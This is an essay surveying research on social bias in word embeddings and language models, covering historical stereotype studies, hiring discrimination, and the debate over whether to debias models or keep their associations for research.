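Caliskan and colleagues, who are computer scientists, reached a similar view. They found that an embedding trained on ordinary web text reproduced three kinds of human association. Some were morally neutral, such as finding flowers more pleasant than insects. Some were prejudices about race or gender, and others were accurate, such as which careers have more women. The algorithm learns all three in the same way, along with the rest of what words mean. They suggest that people may also pick up prejudices merely through exposure to everyday language. Researchers could hardly study that possibility with a model stripped of those prejudices.

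One of the three, Arvind Narayanan, said in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should treat biases as part of the language, "rather than trying to sanitize or eliminate them", and should decide explicitly which ones are acceptable. If a hiring tool's embedding links nursing with women, its developers can write a rule against using that link and test whether the tool follows it. Deleting the link leaves the tool with less information for recognising a stereotype in someone else's writing.

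Some researchers have worked both on removing bias from embeddings and on using it to study society. James Zou helped develop hard debiasing in 2016 and then co-wrote one of the best-known historical studies based on embeddings. In comments that the blog beSpacific reposted, he said that biases can be systematically removed, but that embeddings can also serve "as a historical lens".

### A century of stereotypes, checked against the census

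*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) uses nine embeddings that other researchers had trained on American English and Google Books texts, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. It uses the Google News embedding for present-day language.

Garg and colleagues measured bias by distance. They averaged the vectors of words for men, such as "he" and "him", to get one vector $\vec v_m$, and did the same for women to get $\vec v_f$. For a list $N$ of neutral words, such as occupations, the bias is

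$$\operatorname{mean}_{w\in N}\big(\|\vec w-\vec v_m\|-\|\vec w-\vec v_f\|\big)$$

A positive value means that the words lie closer to women than to men.

They then compared this measure with the share of women in each occupation according to the US census. In the Google News embedding, the share of women explained 46% of the variation in bias between occupations. Jobs with equal numbers of women and men had almost no bias. The relationship was very similar in every decade, so a historian can compare scores across decades. For example, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation with about 12% women, whether the texts came from the 1910s or the 1990s.

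Embeddings can tell historians things the census cannot, because they capture what people think of a job as well as who does it. Garg and colleagues tested this using ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers on how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding's bias, while the actual share of women in the same occupations explained 41%. When both were included in one regression, only the ratings still helped explain the bias. Researchers cannot survey people who were writing in 1910, so text is one of the few ways to find out what they thought.

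Garg and colleagues compared the embeddings with a study in which people rated 230 adjectives as typical of women or men, in 1977 and again in 1990. Embeddings from the same decades agreed with the ratings well beyond chance. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", became more associated with women over the century, especially after the 1960s. Words for appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", showed no significant trend. When they compared every pair of decades, they found a sharp break between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement.

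For ethnic groups, the researchers used typical surnames instead of pronouns. In 1910, the ten adjectives most strongly associated with Asian surnames relative to White ones included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990, they included "passive", "sensitive" and "complacent". The largest shifts came in the 1960s, when a new law led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration, and in the 1980s, when a second generation of Asian Americans was growing up. In a separate embedding of *New York Times* articles, words about Islam moved closer to words about terrorism after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

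The study leaves out Black Americans because their most typical surnames were almost the same as those of White Americans. This is a large gap in a history of ethnic stereotypes in the United States. Garg and colleagues also warn that published writing may not reflect popular attitudes and that the ranking of any single word is noisy. They present the work as exploratory, so the match between the 1960s break and the women's movement does not prove that the movement caused it.

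### Gender and class in the twentieth century

Sociologists extended the method from stereotypes to how whole categories relate to each other. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built a gender dimension by averaging the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman", a class dimension from pairs such as "rich" and "poor", and a race dimension from pairs such as "black" and "white". A word's projection on each dimension gives its cultural associations.

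As a check, they asked 398 US crowd workers to rate 59 everyday things, including foods, sports and occupations, from 0 to 100. One scale ran from very feminine to very masculine, and there were similar scales for class and race. They then correlated the average ratings with the projections in four embeddings:

| Source of the embedding | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
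| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The correlations for class were between 0.40 and 0.60. Gender is much easier to measure than race, which the books corpus barely captures. Kozlowski and colleagues limited their historical analysis to gender and class because Google Books was also their source for earlier decades, and because the usual words for racial groups changed several times over the century.

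They trained a separate embedding on US books from each decade between 1900 and 1999. "Nurse" stayed feminine but became steadily less so, and it came to be associated with a higher class. "Engineer" slowly became less masculine. "Journalist" shifted from masculine to feminine over the century, although most journalists were still men. The crowd workers also rated it slightly feminine, which suggests that the embedding captured a real change in the job's image rather than in its workforce.

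The angle between two dimensions also measures how related they are, and unrelated dimensions are at roughly 90 degrees. In the first half of the century, the upper-class end of the class dimension leaned towards the feminine end of the gender dimension. Words for high status also lay close to "beautiful" and "graceful". By the final decades, class and gender were almost unrelated, and high status had moved closer to "educated" and "employed". Kozlowski and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect femininity to gain status as more women took paid jobs. They suggest that the popular image of wealth shifted from the aristocrat to the educated professional.

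They also compared British and American books from 1890 to 1910. "Africa", "Asia" and "India" were strongly associated with femininity in British texts but were closer to neutral in American ones. This fits a long-standing theory that colonial powers portrayed the people and places they ruled as feminine. The period's usual word for Black people was much more strongly associated with the lower class in American texts than in British ones.

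Other researchers have since applied similar measures to many more countries and languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied translated versions of WEAT to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. *Sexist textbooks* measured gender bias in 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries.

Kozlowski and colleagues reject debiasing embeddings for cultural analysis. They argue that embeddings contain bias because they accurately reflect cultures that are full of it, so analysts will rarely want to remove it.

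### Why a debiased embedding hides the change

Removing gender signals would make it harder for researchers to trace how writers' views of an occupation changed. Suppose the projection of "nurse" on the gender direction falls from 0.6 in an early decade to 0.3 in a later one. These numbers are invented, but Kozlowski and colleagues found a decline of this kind. A historian would conclude from the drop that writers came to see nursing as less of a woman's job.

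Now suppose that someone hard-debiases both embeddings before the historian gets them. Neutralizing subtracts the gender component $(\vec w\cdot g)\,g$ from the vector for "nurse" and rescales the result, so the projection of the new vector $\vec w'$ on the gender direction $g$ is

$$\vec w'\cdot g=\frac{\vec w\cdot g-(\vec w\cdot g)(g\cdot g)}{\|\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\|}=0$$

because $g\cdot g=1$. The result is zero whatever the original projection was:

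| | Earlier decade | Later decade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Hard-debiased embeddings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mislead a historian more than a missing value would, because it looks like a finding that writers in the earlier decade thought nursing equally suited to women and men. With a missing value, the historian would know to look for another source. Some gender information may survive elsewhere in the vectors, but the historian no longer has the scale that researchers checked against surveys.

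A different measure does not avoid the problem. Garg and colleagues used distances, but distances depend on the same projection. For vectors of length one,

$$\|\vec w-\vec v_m\|^2-\|\vec w-\vec v_f\|^2=\|\vec v_m\|^2-\|\vec v_f\|^2+2\,\vec w\cdot(\vec v_f-\vec v_m)$$

Hard debiasing makes pairs such as "he" and "she" mirror images of each other. If both word lists consist of such pairs, $\vec v_m$ and $\vec v_f$ have the same length, so the first two terms on the right cancel. The difference $\vec v_f-\vec v_m$ then lies entirely along the gender direction, where the neutral word has no component, so the last term is also zero. Every occupation would be equally far from the vectors for women and men in every decade.

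The angle between class and gender would also become useless. The definitions of "rich" and "poor" don't involve gender, so hard debiasing would remove these words' gender components. A class dimension built from them would be at exactly 90 degrees to gender in both the 1900s and the 1990s. The embeddings would no longer show class and gender gradually separating over the century, which is one of the main findings of *The Geometry of Culture*.

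An edit can remove everything a particular researcher needs from an embedding and leave almost everything else intact, so benchmarks for general quality would show little sign of the loss. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated that the gender dimension accounts for only 0.57% of the variation among all the vectors in the Google News embedding, and the race dimension for 0.48%. This fits the 2016 result that debiasing barely changed benchmark scores.

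Researchers can use the original file, as defenders of removal suggest, only if someone publishes it. Both studies relied partly on embeddings that other people had trained, and neither group could have run its checks on Google News text if Google had released only a debiased version.

### Finding a bias that nobody had listed

Unedited embeddings also let researchers look for associations that no engineer has thought to correct. Feminist philosophers and linguists have long argued that people treat men as the default human being and women as a special case. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) tested this using an embedding trained on more than 630 billion words of web text. It compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 words for women.

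The words for people were more similar to the words for men, with an effect size of 0.465, which is medium by the usual standards. The researchers then tried 538 words for personality traits and 252 verbs for things people do or have done to them. Both sets were closer to the words for men, with smaller effects of 0.286 and 0.264.

Words for women were also closer to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "sympathetic", than to stereotypically masculine ones, such as "outspoken". Words for men were about equally close to both. In this text, descriptions of men can apparently include almost any human trait, while descriptions of women include a narrower set. WEAT would have missed this pattern because it reports only the difference between the results for men and those for women.

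Bailey and colleagues found that several simpler explanations did not account for their result. English speakers sometimes use "he" for a person of unknown gender, but the result held when the researchers dropped such words. Word frequency did not explain it either, since words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women. The result also held with another algorithm and with an embedding trained on medical research and clinical notes, where a bias towards men could affect women's health care.

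Hard debiasing treats every word outside its list of gendered words as neutral, so it would presumably have put "person" at an equal distance from "man" and "woman" before anyone had checked which was closer. Bailey and colleagues still hope their findings will guide future debiasing, which they say has so far overlooked this bias. Their study supports keeping an unedited copy for measurement more than using one in products.

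### Judges' language and their decisions

The studies of whole societies cannot connect an association in text with the behaviour of the person who wrote it. *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024) can make this connection because US appeals court judges write a great deal and also make decisions on record. These judges do not take psychological tests of gender bias for researchers, so their writing is the best available evidence of their attitudes.

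Starting from 380,000 published opinions, Ash and colleagues trained separate embeddings on the majority opinions of each judge. They then measured what they call gender slant:

$$\text{slant}=\cos\big(\overrightarrow{\text{male}}-\overrightarrow{\text{female}},\;\overrightarrow{\text{career}}-\overrightarrow{\text{family}}\big)$$

Each term is an average over ten words, such as "company" and "employee" for career. A slant near 1 means the judge's writing links men with careers and women with families in the same way that it distinguishes men from women. A slant of 0 means there is no such link.

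An embedding trained on one judge's writing is unstable because the corpus is small, so the researchers trained 25 embeddings per judge, each on a random resample of the judge's sentences, and took the median slant. They also checked that each judge's gender direction could tell common male first names from female ones. This worked reliably only for judges with at least 1.5 million words of text, which left 139 of about 1,000 judges. Counting how often words appear together would have worked less well, since the median judge wrote only 38 sentences containing both a word for women and a word for family.

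Almost all the judges had a positive slant. Women, younger judges and judges with daughters had less slant. Judges with more slant were less likely to write "he or she". A law student compared pairs of opinions, all in favour of women's rights, and found less empathy towards women in those by high-slant judges.

Courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so high-slant judges do not get systematically different cases. Ash and colleagues could therefore compare decisions. For each increase of one standard deviation in slant:

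| Decision | Change in percentage points | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Voting against expanding women's rights | +4.1 | +7% |
| Reversing a female trial judge, compared with a male one | +1 | +5% |
| Assigning a woman to write the court's opinion | −1.7 | −4.5% |

High-slant judges also cited fewer opinions by women, though this result was less robust. Slant made little or no difference to how judges treated Democratic appointees or colleagues from racial minorities, so it seems to be specific to gender.

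This is stronger evidence than a correlation with the census because it connects the wording of opinions with consequences for women. It does not prove that a judge's attitudes cause the decisions. Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, but slant is not randomly assigned to judges, so those who write in stereotypes may also differ from others in ways that the controls for sex, party and other characteristics miss.

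Hard-debiasing each judge's embedding would have removed the gender components of the career words. The only gender information left in the comparison would have come from words in the family list, such as "wife" and "son". The differences between judges would then have had little to do with how they wrote about women and work.

### Black and White women in the nineteenth-century South

All the studies above measure gender and race separately, if they measure race at all. Many scholars consider this a serious limitation. The theory of intersectionality holds that categories such as race and gender change each other's meaning, so a researcher can't describe the position of Black women by combining findings about women with findings about Black people.

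Two related ideas explain why it matters whose texts a model learns from. Donna Haraway argued in her theory of situated knowledge that people always know the world from a particular social position, which lets them see some things and hides others. In 1903, W. E. B. Du Bois used the term "double consciousness" to describe how Black Americans had to see themselves both through their own experience and through the eyes of White people who looked at them with contempt and pity. On this view, a society has no single set of meanings for an embedding to capture. "Home" and "work" can mean different things to an enslaved woman and to the woman who legally owns her.

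Laura Nelson tried to measure such differences in a 2021 study, which Nelson and Einhorn describe. Nelson trained an embedding on narratives from the nineteenth-century US South, then added and subtracted word vectors to represent combined social positions. In the simplest version, the sum of the vectors for "black" and "woman" represents Black women, and the sum for "white" and "woman" represents White women. The researcher then measures how close each combined vector is to vectors for the domestic sphere, the economy and high culture.

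Black and White women were both closer to the domestic sphere than men were, but Black women had stronger links to the economy and White women to culture. Nelson and Einhorn connect this pattern with slavery, unequal labour and unequal access to cultural institutions. The two groups had very different social worlds, even though they lived in the same region and within the same institutions.

A measure of gender alone would have found that women belonged to the domestic sphere and would have missed the division between them. A measure of race alone would have found a difference in economic and cultural associations but would have missed what the two groups of women shared. To see why removal matters here, let $\vec e$ be the vector for a sphere of life, $\vec b$ the one for "black", and $\vec f$ and $\vec m$ the ones for "woman" and "man". The association of Black women with that sphere, before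 dividing by the vectors' lengths, is

$$\vec e\cdot(\vec b+\vec f)=\vec e\cdot\vec b+\vec e\cdot\vec f$$

Hard debiasing for gender makes $\vec e\cdot\vec f$ equal to $\vec e\cdot\vec m$, so Black women and Black men get the same score. Doing the same for race gives Black women and White women the same score. Debiasing for both gives all four groups the same score.

The equation also limits what the method can detect. Because it simply adds the vectors for race and gender, the difference between Black women and White women comes only from the words for race. Before the division by length, this difference is the same as the one between Black men and White men. The method can therefore locate a group by race and gender together, but it can hardly detect something true of Black women alone, which is what intersectionality emphasises. Nelson and Einhorn themselves describe the vector operations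 in these early studies as relatively simple.

Kozlowski and colleagues also combined categories by placing the same words on class and race dimensions at once. In the Google News embedding, opera was upper-class and White, while jazz was upper-class and Black. Hip hop and rap were working-class and Black, and bluegrass was White and much lower in class than opera. The signs of high status therefore differ by race, which neither dimension could show alone. But these positions measure reputation, which can differ from a genre's history. Both the embedding and the crowd workers placed techno on the White side, although music historians trace it to Black artists in Detroit.

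### Asking models that have learned from one community

In Nelson's study and the study of judges, the choice of texts determines whose view the embedding represents. Ted Underwood, a scholar of literature and information science, applied this principle to newer language models in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* (2021). He argues that in historical research, biased data is usually a reason to train more models on a wider range of biases, because historians learn by comparing perspectives. They could train separate models on different publications or periods, or one model on texts labeled with their dates. But few universities can afford to train many large models.

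A cheaper option is to continue training an existing model on texts from one group, which is called fine-tuning. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, did this with GPT-Neo, a small open model. They made six versions, each trained on 1.5 to 2.8 million pairs of posts and replies from a different source. The sources included a Christian forum, a Muslim forum and NoNewNormal, a Reddit group that opposed Covid restrictions and that Reddit later banned.

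They then gave every version the same 266 prompts, such as a question about what it thinks of a certain group, and generated 50 replies to each. Software scored how positive or negative each reply was. A generative model has an advantage over a count of words here, because researchers can ask directly about any group instead of searching millions of posts for mentions of it. Some of the average scores were:

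| Model | Christians | Muslims | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.224 | 0.154 |
| Christian forum | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| Muslim forum | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.018 | 0.000 | −0.067 |

GPT-Neo already favoured Christians over Muslims by 0.13 before fine-tuning. The gap grew to 0.24 after training on the Christian forum and shrank to 0.03 after training on the Muslim one. The gap between White and Black people started at 0.07, vanished after training on the Christian forum and stayed about the same after training on NoNewNormal. Only the training texts differed, so they must account for the differences between the versions.

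The scores are less trustworthy as measures of what the communities believe. The scoring software counts "poor" as a negative word and treats "gay" as toxic, so replies can score badly just for repeating the prompt. Some prejudice may carry over from the original model. Wald and Pfahler also had no outside check comparable to the census or a survey, so the match between a model's replies and its community's opinions remains an assumption.

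The largest chat models are harder to use in this way because they blend so many sources that they no longer represent any particular group. Nelson and Einhorn discuss two ways to recover a point of view. One is to train a model only on texts from a certain period. Talkie-1930, for example, uses texts from 1930 or earlier. The other is steering, which means strengthening a chosen feature inside a model while it runs. Engineers have used steering to make a model write as if obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Sociologists would like to use it to bring out the outlook of, say, a suffragist or a Black woman in the segregated South. Nobody has yet shown that this produces a valid historical perspective. Steering of this kind would also require the model to have usable internal representations of race and gender, which concept erasure removes.

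## The case for deciding by purpose

Fair hiring software needs an embedding without biased associations, while research on stereotypes needs those associations intact. Some researchers therefore ask what a system is for before they decide whether to remove anything from it. In *The Bias Dilemma* (2022), the philosopher Deery and the data scientist Bailey defend this approach in detail. They argue that removing biased associations and keeping them both have ethical drawbacks, which people have to weigh separately for each application.

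### Accurate records and right conduct

The argument uses two standards. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully a system represents what exists, which for a language model is how people use language. Normative correctness is how well its output matches how people ought to speak or act, on some moral view. A photograph of someone robbing a shop is descriptively accurate if it shows the robber's face clearly. The robbery is normatively incorrect, but that doesn't make the photograph bad.

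Deery and Bailey imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs the morally objectionable parts of a scene. If someone robbed a shop in front of it, the camera would blur the robbery, and the police could not use the picture to identify the robber. Similarly, a recording that left out a manager's racist remarks could not be used to show that the manager made them. In both cases, an edit made for moral reasons removes the evidence needed to hold someone responsible.

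An embedding, like a camera, records what it is given. When it completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", the result is sexist because it reflects how people write. Better training on the same texts would not help, because a more accurate record of sexist writing is still sexist.

People can face a similar conflict. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu, who describes a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a good guide to who works there. A guest who assumes that a Black stranger is on the staff has evidence for the assumption but still wrongs the stranger by making it. However, a guest who ignores the evidence risks having inaccurate beliefs.

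A system can be accurate in one respect and not in another. The definition of "woman" does not involve being a "homemaker", so an embedding that places the two words close together is accurate about how people use them but not about what they mean. A system can also seem accurate when it is not. Kodak matched its early colour printing to an image of a White model, so photographs often showed darker skin badly. Deery and Bailey use this example to warn that a language model may also misrepresent some people's speech while seeming to record everyone's.

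### The dilemma and the four cases

A developer with an accurate but biased model can debias it, which withholds ethically useful information, or leave it alone, which risks amplifying the bias. Deery and Bailey describe two ways this happens. First, a model can repeat a stereotype to far more people than originally wrote it, and repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim. Second, some of those readers then write similar things, and their writing becomes training data for later models.

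The dilemma arises in only one of four possible cases, to which Deery and Bailey give playful names:

| | Normatively correct output | Normatively incorrect output |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptively accurate model** | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| **Descriptively inaccurate model** | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

In Utopia-land, there is nothing to correct, but a model can only get there once people stop expressing prejudice in the texts it learns from. In Disaster-land, the output is both biased and wrong about how people use language, so correcting it loses no accurate information. In Fantasy-land, the output is morally acceptable but doesn't match reality. Models there may fail at their tasks, though Deery and Bailey accept that they are sometimes preferable because they counteract amplification.

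A correction destroys something of value only in Dilemma-land, and only when the bias there results from the accuracy. If an accurate model produces a sexist sentence because of a programming error, the developer can simply fix the error.

In practice, one model can fall under different cases for different attributes. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues checked a Google Books embedding against survey ratings and found that it captured gender much better than race. The embedding may pose a real dilemma about gender, but there is much less reason to preserve its race associations. Part of the dispute between Bender, Gebru and colleagues and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg is whether large language models are accurate enough for the dilemma to arise.

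### How much room each application leaves

Deery and Bailey consider how much a developer can correct in several applications without defeating the system's purpose. In speech recognition, the developer can't correct anything. If someone says "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave", the transcript has to contain those words. They imagine watching a speech by Donald Trump with broken sound and live captions. If the captions turned the speech into an eloquent defence of feminism, viewers couldn't judge what Trump had said.

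Translation allows a little more choice, because most sentences have several acceptable translations. A sexist sentence must remain sexist in translation, but the system should not add stereotypes that the original lacks. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", and Google Translate used to turn "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor". Since 2018, it has offered both versions and let the user choose.

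That solution did not extend to longer passages. Deery and Bailey entered "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." Google Translate put it into Turkish correctly, but when they translated it back into English, the second sentence became "She is a nurse." "She" matches a general pattern in how people write about nurses, but it is wrong here because the passage says that the nurse is John's brother. Correcting this kind of bias makes a translation more accurate, so there is no dilemma.

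Captioning leaves more freedom, because a caption can include only a few of the many true things about a picture. For a photo of a woman kitesurfing, "woman kitesurfing" is a good caption and "woman sailing" is barely adequate. "A disobedient wife" would be unacceptable even if her husband had forbidden her to kitesurf, since it implies that women should not do such things.

Dialogue systems leave the most room for judgement because the right standard depends on what the user asks. If a user asks how obedient a proper wife should be, the system should never answer that she should be as obedient as a slave, although a speech recogniser must transcribe those words if someone says them. If the user asks what Aristotle said about wives, the system may report the view.

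Search is harder to classify. In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, and Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher share of women. The change may encourage girls to imagine themselves in the job, but it may also hide the disparity from people who could use it as evidence of injustice. Deery and Bailey do not say Google made the wrong decision. They doubt this is a true case of the dilemma, because search results reflect company decisions and manipulation by users, and so may never have been accurate.

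Changing the search results also seems to sacrifice little information compared with editing a historical embedding. Anyone who wants to know how many chief executives are women can count them, which is more reliable than looking at a page of photographs. Historians who study stereotypes rarely have such an alternative to the embedding.

### Correcting the output

Deery and Bailey usually prefer to correct a system's output rather than the model behind it, because each application needs something different. They compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen. The panel may still be prejudiced, but it cannot see whether the musician is a woman, so the prejudice has less effect.

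This comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs. The screen withholds information about gender before the panel decides, which is closer to deleting names from CVs than to correcting the panel's decisions afterwards. But it does so for only one decision, and nobody has to hide the musicians' gender from a sociologist who wants to study orchestras. The comparison therefore supports limiting the use of gender according to the purpose, whether or not the limit applies to the output.

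Deery and Bailey also have practical reasons for leaving models alone. They doubt that hard debiasing can remove every bias, and they point out that it needs people at several stages, who may introduce their own prejudices. They compare the result to an old television that needs constant retuning. They also expect debiased models to do worse at tasks that depend on how people use words, such as detecting a text's sentiment. This last claim is their weakest, since hard debiasing barely changed benchmark scores in 2016, and Prost and colleagues lost almost no accuracy with a stronger version.

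In *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models* (2024), Poibeau also argues that corrections should depend on how a model is used, so developers would filter output differently in a public chat system, a professional writing tool and a program that deletes harmful posts without human review. Poibeau interviewed engineers, think tank members and regulators, who all preferred regulating applications to regulating models. The sample was small, but the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach, setting stricter requirements for riskier uses.

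### Rankings that nobody reads as text

Output is easiest to correct when it is a sentence that someone can check. Many systems compare vectors and produce a ranking, and no single position in a ranking looks sexist. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated such a system in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used three language models to turn CVs and job descriptions into vectors, and varied the first names on the CVs using 120 names associated with Black and White women and men. The system then selected the CVs whose vectors were closest to each job description's.

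GeekWire reported in *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test* that the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Wilson and Caliskan found that, in some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases. CV length and how common a name was in the corpus also affected which CVs the models selected.

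A little arithmetic shows how gender enters such a ranking. Let $d$ be the vector for a CV, $j$ the vector for a job description and $g$ the gender direction, all of length one. If $d'$ and $j'$ are what remains of $d$ and $j$ without their gender components, the similarity score is

$$d\cdot j=d'\cdot j'+(d\cdot g)(j\cdot g)$$

The last term is the contribution of gender. Suppose the description of a programming job has a gender projection of −0.15, on the male side. Mary's and John's CVs are identical except that hers has a gender projection of 0.10 and his has one of −0.10. Gender then lowers Mary's score by 0.015 and raises John's by 0.015. If 200 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80, this difference of 0.03 amounts to about 60 places in the ranking. A recruiter who sees only the top ten would have no reason to suspect that gender affected the order.

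The company running the ranking can therefore subtract $(d\cdot g)(j\cdot g)$ from each score, which leaves $d'\cdot j'$. Apart from rescaling, this is the same calculation as removing the gender direction from both vectors. But the stored embedding stays unchanged, so a sociologist could still use the embedding to measure stereotypes.

This kind of correction requires access to the vectors, which an employer who buys a finished shortlist does not have. The University of Washington (2024) noted in its announcement of Wilson and Caliskan's study that many hiring systems are proprietary and that, outside a New York City law, there was no independent regulatory audit of them. Subtracting a single direction would also miss gender clues encoded elsewhere in the vectors.

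A company also cannot assume that it knows which group a model favours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen chat models on résumé screening and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest-style system in the group, significantly favoured men. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two had no clear preference. A correction based on Wilson and Caliskan's results would have made most of these models less balanced.

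Two outputs of the same model may need opposite corrections. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more qualified and hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. Raising every score for women would have reduced the gap in pay but increased the one in hiring. The researchers tried two changes to the prompt, and neither reduced the bias.

Of the controls outside the model, instructions are the easiest to apply, and other evidence on them is mixed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, cites earlier findings that small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse the direction of a bias. It also cites a recommendation to remove names from CVs as a minimum safeguard, although a CV's phrasing can still reveal the applicant's gender.

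In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, editing the race and gender directions reduced bias when anti-bias instructions failed to. This is the strongest evidence that developers sometimes have to intervene inside the model. It counts against relying on output control but fits well with deciding by purpose. Because the edit applies only while the model is running, an employer could use it when screening applicants, and a researcher could run the same model without it.

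### Can "is" and "ought" be separated?

Deery and Bailey's argument works only if people can tell a description from a moral judgement. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that fairness tests for language models often leave this distinction unclear. They reviewed 37 sets of tests and sorted their components into three kinds. Descriptive tests ask about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests ask for a judgement based on a stated value, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

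More than half of the tests were correlation tests. One example compares the occupations a model gives when it completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". If the model writes "nurse" more often for women, it may be describing the workforce accurately or repeating a stereotype, and the test includes no standard for deciding which matters. Wang and colleagues left such tests out of their own benchmark because they considered them too vague.

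People can use the distance between "nurse" and "she" in an embedding to describe past writing or to rank applicants. We need to know which use is intended, as well as the distance, to decide whether to remove the gender signal. This is a good argument for deciding case by case.

People can separate facts from values even when the subject is a moral rule, as long as the question is specific enough. In one of Wang and colleagues' legal questions, a clothing shop bans headwear for its employees. The model has to say which item the shop could refuse to let an applicant wear to an interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the answer is the cap. The law expresses a value, but a model can state what the law requires as a fact without endorsing that value.

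Attempts to impose a value can still corrupt a factual answer. Wang and colleagues gave three large models instructions designed to reduce bias, such as not to rely on stereotypes. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither women nor men were. This is close to what the iBlur does, since the new answers left out a fact that someone might need to show that an inequality exists. The instructions had a much larger effect on the normative questions, so they mostly changed judgement rather than factual knowledge.

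Testing whether a model has the facts is also hard. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses only the normative part of this benchmark. It excludes the descriptive part because a wrong answer there could mean either that the model refuses to recognise a difference between groups or that it lacks the relevant statistic.

A deeper objection to the normative standard is that people disagree about it. Poibeau argues that debiasing always reflects a point of view, because no neutral norm exists against which to measure bias. People in different countries and with different politics see the association between gender and occupation differently, and the methods for removing bias could equally be used to introduce an ideology. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, likewise call bias and fairness "essentially contested concepts". Deery and Bailey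 can accept this, since they define normative correctness relative to some conception of how the world should be. But then the advice to decide by purpose is incomplete until someone specifies whose conception to use.

The descriptive standard also depends on human choices, because someone has to choose what the model should describe. Deery and Bailey reply that context affects which information is relevant, not whether it is accurate. A family photograph may show both smiling faces and a hole in the gutter. The faces matter on a holiday card and the hole matters to a builder, but the photograph is equally accurate in both uses. This reply works for a photograph that already contains both details, but less well for an embedding, because whoever selects the training texts has already decided whose language it will record.

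So the two standards are distinct, but applying either one involves judgement, which weakens any claim that an unedited model is neutral. The iBlur is still not a good camera, and studying a prejudice is still different from acting on it.

### Subtracting gender in order to study it

Some researchers remove a signal because doing so helps them find something else, whereas Deery and Bailey treat debiasing mainly as a loss of information for researchers. In October 2015, the year before hard debiasing appeared, the historian Ben Schmidt trained an embedding on about 14 million student reviews from the website RateMyProfessors. In *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015), he asked how words would relate to each other if language had no gendered patterns.

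Schmidt used vector rejection, which removes from one vector the part that points along another. For example, Schmidt took the vector for "bank" in an embedding of old newspapers and rejected "cashier", "depositors" and "check" from it. Apart from "bank" itself, the closest word to the result was "river". To remove gender from the reviews, Schmidt rejected the difference between "he" and "she" from every word, and then the difference between "man" and "woman". This is the same arithmetic as neutralizing, but Schmidt applied it to gendered words too.

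In the original embedding, the words closest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". With gender removed, they included "he", "his" and "guy". "Guy" rose from 1,826th closest to roughly sixth. "Professor" also replaced "teacher" among the closest words. Schmidt suggests that students are more likely to call men "professor", either because women more often hold junior posts or because students show women less respect.

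Removing gender also revealed which criticisms of women resemble different criticisms of men. The closest word to "bossy" was "pushy" before the removal, and afterwards "arrogant" and "cocky" were fairly close as well. Students seem to use these words in similar contexts, but the difference in gender had kept them apart in the embedding.

Schmidt used this effect to search for "gendered synonyms", meaning words that play the same role in reviews of women and of men. The search started by using the original embedding to list words that leaned towards either gender. It then looked in the genderless embedding for pairs in which each word was the other's closest match on the opposite list. There were 377 such pairs. Schmidt ranked them by how much of the distance between the words remained after gender was gone:

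$$\text{share remaining}=\frac{1-\text{similarity without gender}}{1-\text{original similarity}}$$

If two words had an original similarity of 0.4 and a genderless similarity of 0.9, the share of their difference remaining would be 0.1 divided by 0.6, or about 17%, and gender would account for the other 83%. Schmidt was unsure whether this was the right way to compare angles, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

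The best matches were obvious ones, such as "he" and "she". Further down the list were pairs such as these:

| Word leaning towards men | Word leaning towards women |
|---|---|
| genius | goddess |
| surgeon | nurse |
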